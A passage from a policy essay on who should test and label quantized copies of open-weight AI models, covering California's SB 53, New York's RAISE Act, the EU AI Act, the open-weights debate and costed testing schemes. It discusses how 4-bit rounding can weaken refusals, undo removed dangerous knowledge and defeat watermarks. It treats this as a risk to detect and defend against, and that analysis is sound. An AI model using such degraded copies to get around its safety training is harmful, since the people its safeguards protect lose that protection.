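Ordinary post-training quantization fits the second description, although the bill didn't name it. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. An uploader who only quantized a model would not have become its developer. The calibration in the earlier example would have to be about two billion times larger to cross the fine-tuning threshold.

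The bill also required developers to be able to shut down the copies of their models under their control. They had to consider what other people might do with the weights, but they didn't have to recall files they couldn't reach.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the category of derivatives. It applies to "frontier developers", who have trained a model using more computation than that or begun to. Someone who only quantizes downloaded weights has done neither, so the law doesn't appear to cover them, even if the model is a frontier model.

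The original developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define "substantially modified" and leaves large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide what counts, so a developer could include official quantized versions or leave them out.

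The required report covers matters such as the model's languages, intended uses and conditions of use, but it doesn't have to state how many bits each weight uses. A large developer could therefore summarise a risk assessment of the 16-bit weights and release a 4-bit version alongside them without saying which one it tested. If that made the summary materially misleading, the state's attorney general might have a case, because the law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

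New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments after its signing brought it close to California's SB 53, and its duties fall mainly on large developers of frontier models. They must report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents. Like SB 53, the Act has no rule for numerical precision, and by the same reasoning it probably doesn't apply to people who only quantize published weights.

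The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Quantization-aware distillation uses the same technique, but a recovery phase like the one for Apertus would cost a tiny fraction of that.

### Platforms and deployers

None of these laws on advanced models makes a platform responsible for a quantized file merely for hosting it. In the guidelines' example, a developer that uploads a model to another company's repository remains the provider. Other laws do require platforms to deal with valid copyright complaints, so a developer can ask a platform to remove a copy that breaches a licence. For a file that is faulty but properly licensed, the platform's own rules matter more.

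A company that builds a product on a quantized copy has its own duties. Under the AI Act, it may be the provider of an AI system, in which case the rules depend on what the system does. It can also become the provider of the underlying model if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the company sells its product there.

Suppose a hobbyist publishes a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B that has lost most of its refusals, and a French company uses it in a support service for vulnerable people. If the hobbyist included Meta's notices and didn't know about the fault, Meta probably can't use the licence to demand the file's removal. The hobbyist used far too little computation to become a provider. Meta remains the provider of the original, but a model this small falls well below the EU and California thresholds for extra safety duties. That leaves the French company responsible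 for its service under the rules for AI systems and ordinary liability law, though it may know the least about how the hobbyist made the file.

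## Who should decide

The French company at the end of the last section is responsible for a fault that someone else introduced, in a file it knows little about. Each decision would be better left to someone who can detect a fault and do something about it. That is hard to arrange because the developer controls only the first release of the weights, and strangers may then publish hundreds of quantized copies.

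### A debate about whole models

Most of the public argument is about whether anyone should restrict open-weight models at all. In July 2026, technology companies argued against prohibition in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft published on its website. Ergocun (2026), in *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models*, counted 25 signatories on the first day. CBS News later reported more than 70, and by 3 August the list had more than 270.

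The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find and fix faults in a model they can inspect. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to invest in shared evaluation tools.

The letter appeared while Washington was considering sanctions on Chinese developers and a bill that would require a "kill switch" for AI models, according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*. A kill switch could stop a model on a company's own servers, but someone who has downloaded the weights could run them without it.

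Shepard (2026) points out that wider use of open-weight models could raise sales of chips from firms like NVIDIA. Hugging Face, Ollama, LM Studio and Unsloth, which make, host or run many quantized versions, also signed the letter. It doesn't mention quantization and mainly opposes prohibition, so a signatory could support a warning label on a faulty 4-bit copy without contradicting the letter.

Anthropic didn't sign. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), denies that the company has ever sought to ban open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that he also doubts whether broad access favours defenders. In biology, he fears that a capable model could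 help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence would take years.

Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Senator Mark Warner has also called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. They add that critics accuse Anthropic of trying to hamper cheaper Chinese rivals, which Amodei denies. Companies on both sides would profit if their position prevailed.

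Özcan and colleagues, of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose a middle course in which a model becomes more open as its developer demonstrates that it is safe. Developers could still release most models to everyone. For a frontier model above a set danger threshold, only credentialed researchers could download the weights, and they would apply for access much as they now do for medical data at the UK Biobank. Others might experiment with the model in a sandbox without obtaining the weights. Some models might never qualify for any kind of open release.

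An access tier would have to cover quantized copies, because one vetted researcher could defeat the restriction by posting a 4-bit copy publicly. The proposal deals with whole models and doesn't address this. Yet one of the popular downloads Özcan and colleagues use as examples is the uploader TheBloke's quantized copy of Microsoft's Phi-2, which they discuss as a small language model with aims of its own.

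Ferrara's article for Tech Policy Press does address quantized versions, with three proposals:

- Evaluators should record the precision and configuration of the file they tested.
- Tests used for certification should include long, open-ended answers in more than one language.
- Someone should test quantized versions again for bias in such answers, even if they pass the usual short tests.

The first proposal would take little work and doesn't depend on Ferrara's disputed figures for bias. The record should give the quantization method and the file's fingerprint as well as the precision, because two files with the same 4.5 bits per weight can behave differently. The second and third proposals would take more work, and Ferrara doesn't say who should do the retesting. Ferrara also warns against requiring any particular remedy, because one that works on some models may fail on others.

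| Position | What it asks for | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' letter, published by Microsoft | No prohibition of open weights | Whole models |
| Amodei | Mandatory tests before release | Whole models |
| Özcan and colleagues | Tiers of access under common standards | Whole models |
| Ferrara | Evaluations that name the precision, and new tests after compression | Quantized versions |

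### The original developer

Before publishing the weights, the developer can test quantized copies and still change the original model. It also knows what safety training it gave the model and which knowledge it tried to remove, so it knows where rounding could do the most damage.

After publication, the developer has little control over the model. Casper and colleagues report that quantization can make current watermarks (hidden patterns that identify a model or its output) undetectable, so the developer may not be able to use them to track copies. The developer's judgement may also be biased. It has a reason to play down faults in the 4-bit copies if it wants its model to spread, and to exaggerate them if it sells a hosted service.

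Özcan and colleagues object that release decisions rest solely on developers' judgement, with no shared standard. They point out that in 2025 DeepSeek openly released an updated R1 that scored higher on a general capability index than Claude Opus 4, a closed model that Anthropic had warned might give significant help with weapons of mass destruction. The index doesn't measure weapons risk, as they acknowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but outsiders had no common test that could settle the question.

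These objections count against giving the developer the only say, but not against asking it to publish a signed 4-bit reference version with its refusal results. The developer could also publish which test prompts the 16-bit model refused. An uploader could then run a paired test on a 15 GB copy of a 27-billion-parameter model without hardware for the 54 GB original. This comparison would be rougher than running both versions in the same software, but it would reveal a large drop in refusals.

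### The uploader

An uploader chooses the quantization method, the calibration text and the precision, and can often fix a fault by remaking the file. Only the uploader can do this for a copy in their own account.

Files with the same label can also differ. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) describes tests of whether small quantized models can still define rare words. Among models with at least a billion parameters, Q4_K_M versions held up except for Unsloth's version of Llama 3.2 1B, which lost 5 percent. Test results for one uploader's file therefore may not apply to another's.

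Many uploaders are unpaid, however, and a duty to test every file could lead them to publish fewer versions or stop altogether. People with older computers would probably lose most. It would be reasonable to expect more testing from companies such as NVIDIA and Unsloth than from hobbyists.

Disclosure asks much less of a hobbyist than testing does. It takes no computing to write "refusal not tested", and a deployer who reads it knows what to check. Large losses are also cheap to find. Suppose rounding lowers a model's refusal rate by 23 percentage points and changes the label on 30 percent of the prompts. By the formula in the section on testing, the number of prompts needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss is

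    7.85 × 0.30 / 0.23² ≈ 45

compared with several hundred for a loss of 5 points.

When disclosure is voluntary, an uploader who tests a copy and reports a bad result looks worse than one who never tested, and may lose downloads to that rival. More effort from uploaders wouldn't fix this, but the platform could by marking every copy "untested" until its uploader supplies a result.

### The platform

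A platform can see all the copies it hosts and can influence which versions people download without removing any. It can list tested versions first, make one of them the default, or put a notice on a faulty file's page.

Testing every file would be expensive but not absurdly so. Kadadekar needed about one GPU-hour per version of a small model, and Anthropic's bill for editing GLM-5.3 works out at about $2 per GPU-hour. At those rates, this is roughly what refusal tests would cost Hugging Face if each GGUF repository held 20 files:

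| What the platform tests | Files | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All new GGUF models in a month (about 9,200) | 184,000 | $368,000 |
| The 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories, once | 4,000 | $8,000 |

Testing larger models would cost considerably more. But because downloads are so concentrated, a platform could cover many users by testing only the files that become popular. Large-scale automated checks already exist for security. Özcan and colleagues describe Guardian, a scanner from the company Protect AI, which works with Hugging Face and has helped find vulnerabilities in thousands of open models.

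A private company would then influence which models millions of people use, and few of those people would have any say in its rules. The danger is greater if the owner also publishes models, as NVIDIA does. Casper and colleagues, who include a researcher from Hugging Face, add that platforms can struggle to find and remove even models that break their existing rules.

A platform that relied on blunt rules would also remove good files. Kadadekar's results might tempt it to ban AWQ and GPTQ, since seven of the 11 versions in those formats lost at least 12 points of refusal while their quality held. But Al Hakim and colleagues found much smaller changes in slightly larger models. On a set of harmful requests in English, these are the shares of replies that they counted as safe:

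| Model | Full precision | AWQ | GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 92.9% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3% | 80.6% | 78.7% |

The results for Llama varied by about 3 points between runs, so only its GPTQ version shows much sign of a loss. A ban on both formats would have removed two sound versions of Gemma.

Labels are easier to defend than removals. If the platform publishes its prompts and method, anyone can repeat the test, and an uploader who disagrees can appeal with new results. The label should show the change from the original model, so that users can tell a copy that lost refusals by accident from one whose uploader openly removed them. It should also cover refusals of harmless requests.

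Uploaders can move to another site, and people who want to misuse a model can share files privately, so labels would be nearly useless against deliberate misuse. Such evasion matters less for accidental harm, because someone who doesn't know that a copy is faulty has no reason to avoid the warning.

### The deployer

The deployer knows who will use the model and what could go wrong. A loss of caution that hardly matters in a tool for sorting invoices could be disastrous in a service for people at risk of self-harm. No general score can account for that difference. *Saying, Not Knowing* recommends that people who need precise language from a small model quantized below 4 bits validate the exact file they use.

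A deployer can also add safeguards outside the model, such as content filters. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that these filters still help against accidental harm, although people who want to misuse the model can switch them off.

Deployers range from hospitals with technical staff to people who install a chat program on a laptop. The laptop user won't run 600 harmful prompts through two versions of a model, and may not know that there are two versions. Even a capable deployer protects only its own users, and if it finds a fault but doesn't disclose it, the next company will have the same problem.

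It makes sense to hold a business responsible for the quantized version it chooses if it can find out what others have already tested. Private users need a safe default. A simple way for deployers to report faults to the platform would help both groups.

### Regulators and independent evaluators

A regulator can require companies to run tests they would rather skip, and in a democracy it answers to the public. What developers report voluntarily suggests that such requirements might be necessary. Casper and colleagues examined the published documentation for ten of the most-downloaded model families released in 2025 and found that only gpt-oss's reported tests of a version the developer had deliberately modified to be harmful. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

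The UK AI Security Institute considers filtering training data and full-access audits the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open weights. In a full-access audit, outside testers receive the weights and can retrain the model to learn the worst it could do. They could also make 4-bit copies, although the institute's proposal concerns whole models.

Regulation is slow, and thousands of quantized copies appear each month. Özcan and colleagues concede that formal international standards take too long for this field, and suggest that government safety institutes agree on thresholds and test methods in the meantime. But the institutes have different priorities, and a strict institute can't stop a developer in another country. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Has Never Advocated For A Ban On Open-Weights Models*, Amodei accepts that mandatory tests would need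 global support, including from China, to be fully effective.

A slow regulator is less of a problem if it reviews only the first release of a highly capable model's weights, which nobody can reverse. Reviewing each quantized copy would be impractical.

Independent evaluators can work faster, because once the weights are public, a university group can download any copy and test it without the developer's help. But some risk legal trouble for doing so. Casper and colleagues report that some major developers of open-weight models don't promise to protect good-faith safety researchers, and even use legal terms or technical barriers against such tests. A regulator could remove that obstacle without ruling on individual releases.

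### A popular copy with weak refusals

Suppose an uploader publishes a 4-bit AWQ copy of a new chat model with 3 billion parameters. It writes almost as well as the original, but its refusal rate is 23 points lower, the loss that Kadadekar measured in an AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B. The copy gets 100,000 downloads over six weeks, or 42 days, with the most on the first day and a steady fall to zero. The share of downloads that have already happened by day *t* is then

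    1 − (1 − t/42)²

| When someone warns users or replaces the file | Copies already downloaded |
|---|---|
| Before publication | 0 |
| Day 3 | 14,000 |
| Day 14 | 56,000 |
| Day 28 | 89,000 |

Under today's arrangements, quite possibly nobody would notice within the six weeks. Most users rarely make harmful requests, and those who make them on purpose are unlikely to complain when the model answers. The file would also pass an ordinary quality check.

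Each way of dividing authority would change this differently:

| Arrangement | Who would notice | Who could act | What would remain available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer publishes a tested, signed 4-bit version | Anyone who compares the two copies | The developer can warn people, but can't change the uploader's file | The faulty copy and a better alternative |
| Uploader tests refusal and discloses the result | The uploader, before publication | The uploader can repair the file, add a warning or choose another method | A repaired copy, or a faulty one with a warning |
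| Platform labels files and tests popular ones | The platform, within days if it tests promptly | The platform can add a notice, change the default or remove the file | Downloaded copies and uploads on other sites |
| Outside body reviews the first weight release | Probably nobody, because this copy doesn't exist yet | The reviewer can delay the original or warn about methods that damage it | The faulty copy, if the uploader ignores the warning |

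Uploader disclosure gives the best result if the uploader cooperates, because a test with about 45 prompts would probably catch the fault before anyone downloaded the file. A careless uploader would skip the test, leaving the platform as the next party able to act. If the platform automatically tests each file that reaches 10,000 downloads, it would test this one on the third day. The uploader could then replace the file, and most of the 100,000 people would receive the repaired version.

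About 14,000 people would still have the faulty version, and they won't see a notice on the download page unless they return. If the platform had asked users for contact details, or let them subscribe to warnings about a file, it could warn them directly. Requiring everyone to identify themselves would be excessive for an ordinary small model, so voluntary subscriptions seem better. A business that had recorded the file's fingerprint could immediately tell whether the warning applied to its service.

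If the platform took down the faulty copy, it could send users to the developer's signed, tested reference version the same day, instead of leaving them to pick another stranger's file. The developer would need to offer that version in the formats that people's software can run, because a GGUF file is of little use to someone whose software accepts only AWQ.

The outside review adds almost nothing in this case, but it would be the most important of the four if the developer had removed knowledge of biological weapons from a much more capable model and 4-bit rounding brought that knowledge back. Misusers could use a label on the copy to find the right file to download, and removing the file wouldn't stop them from making another. A review before the first release could have caught the fault.
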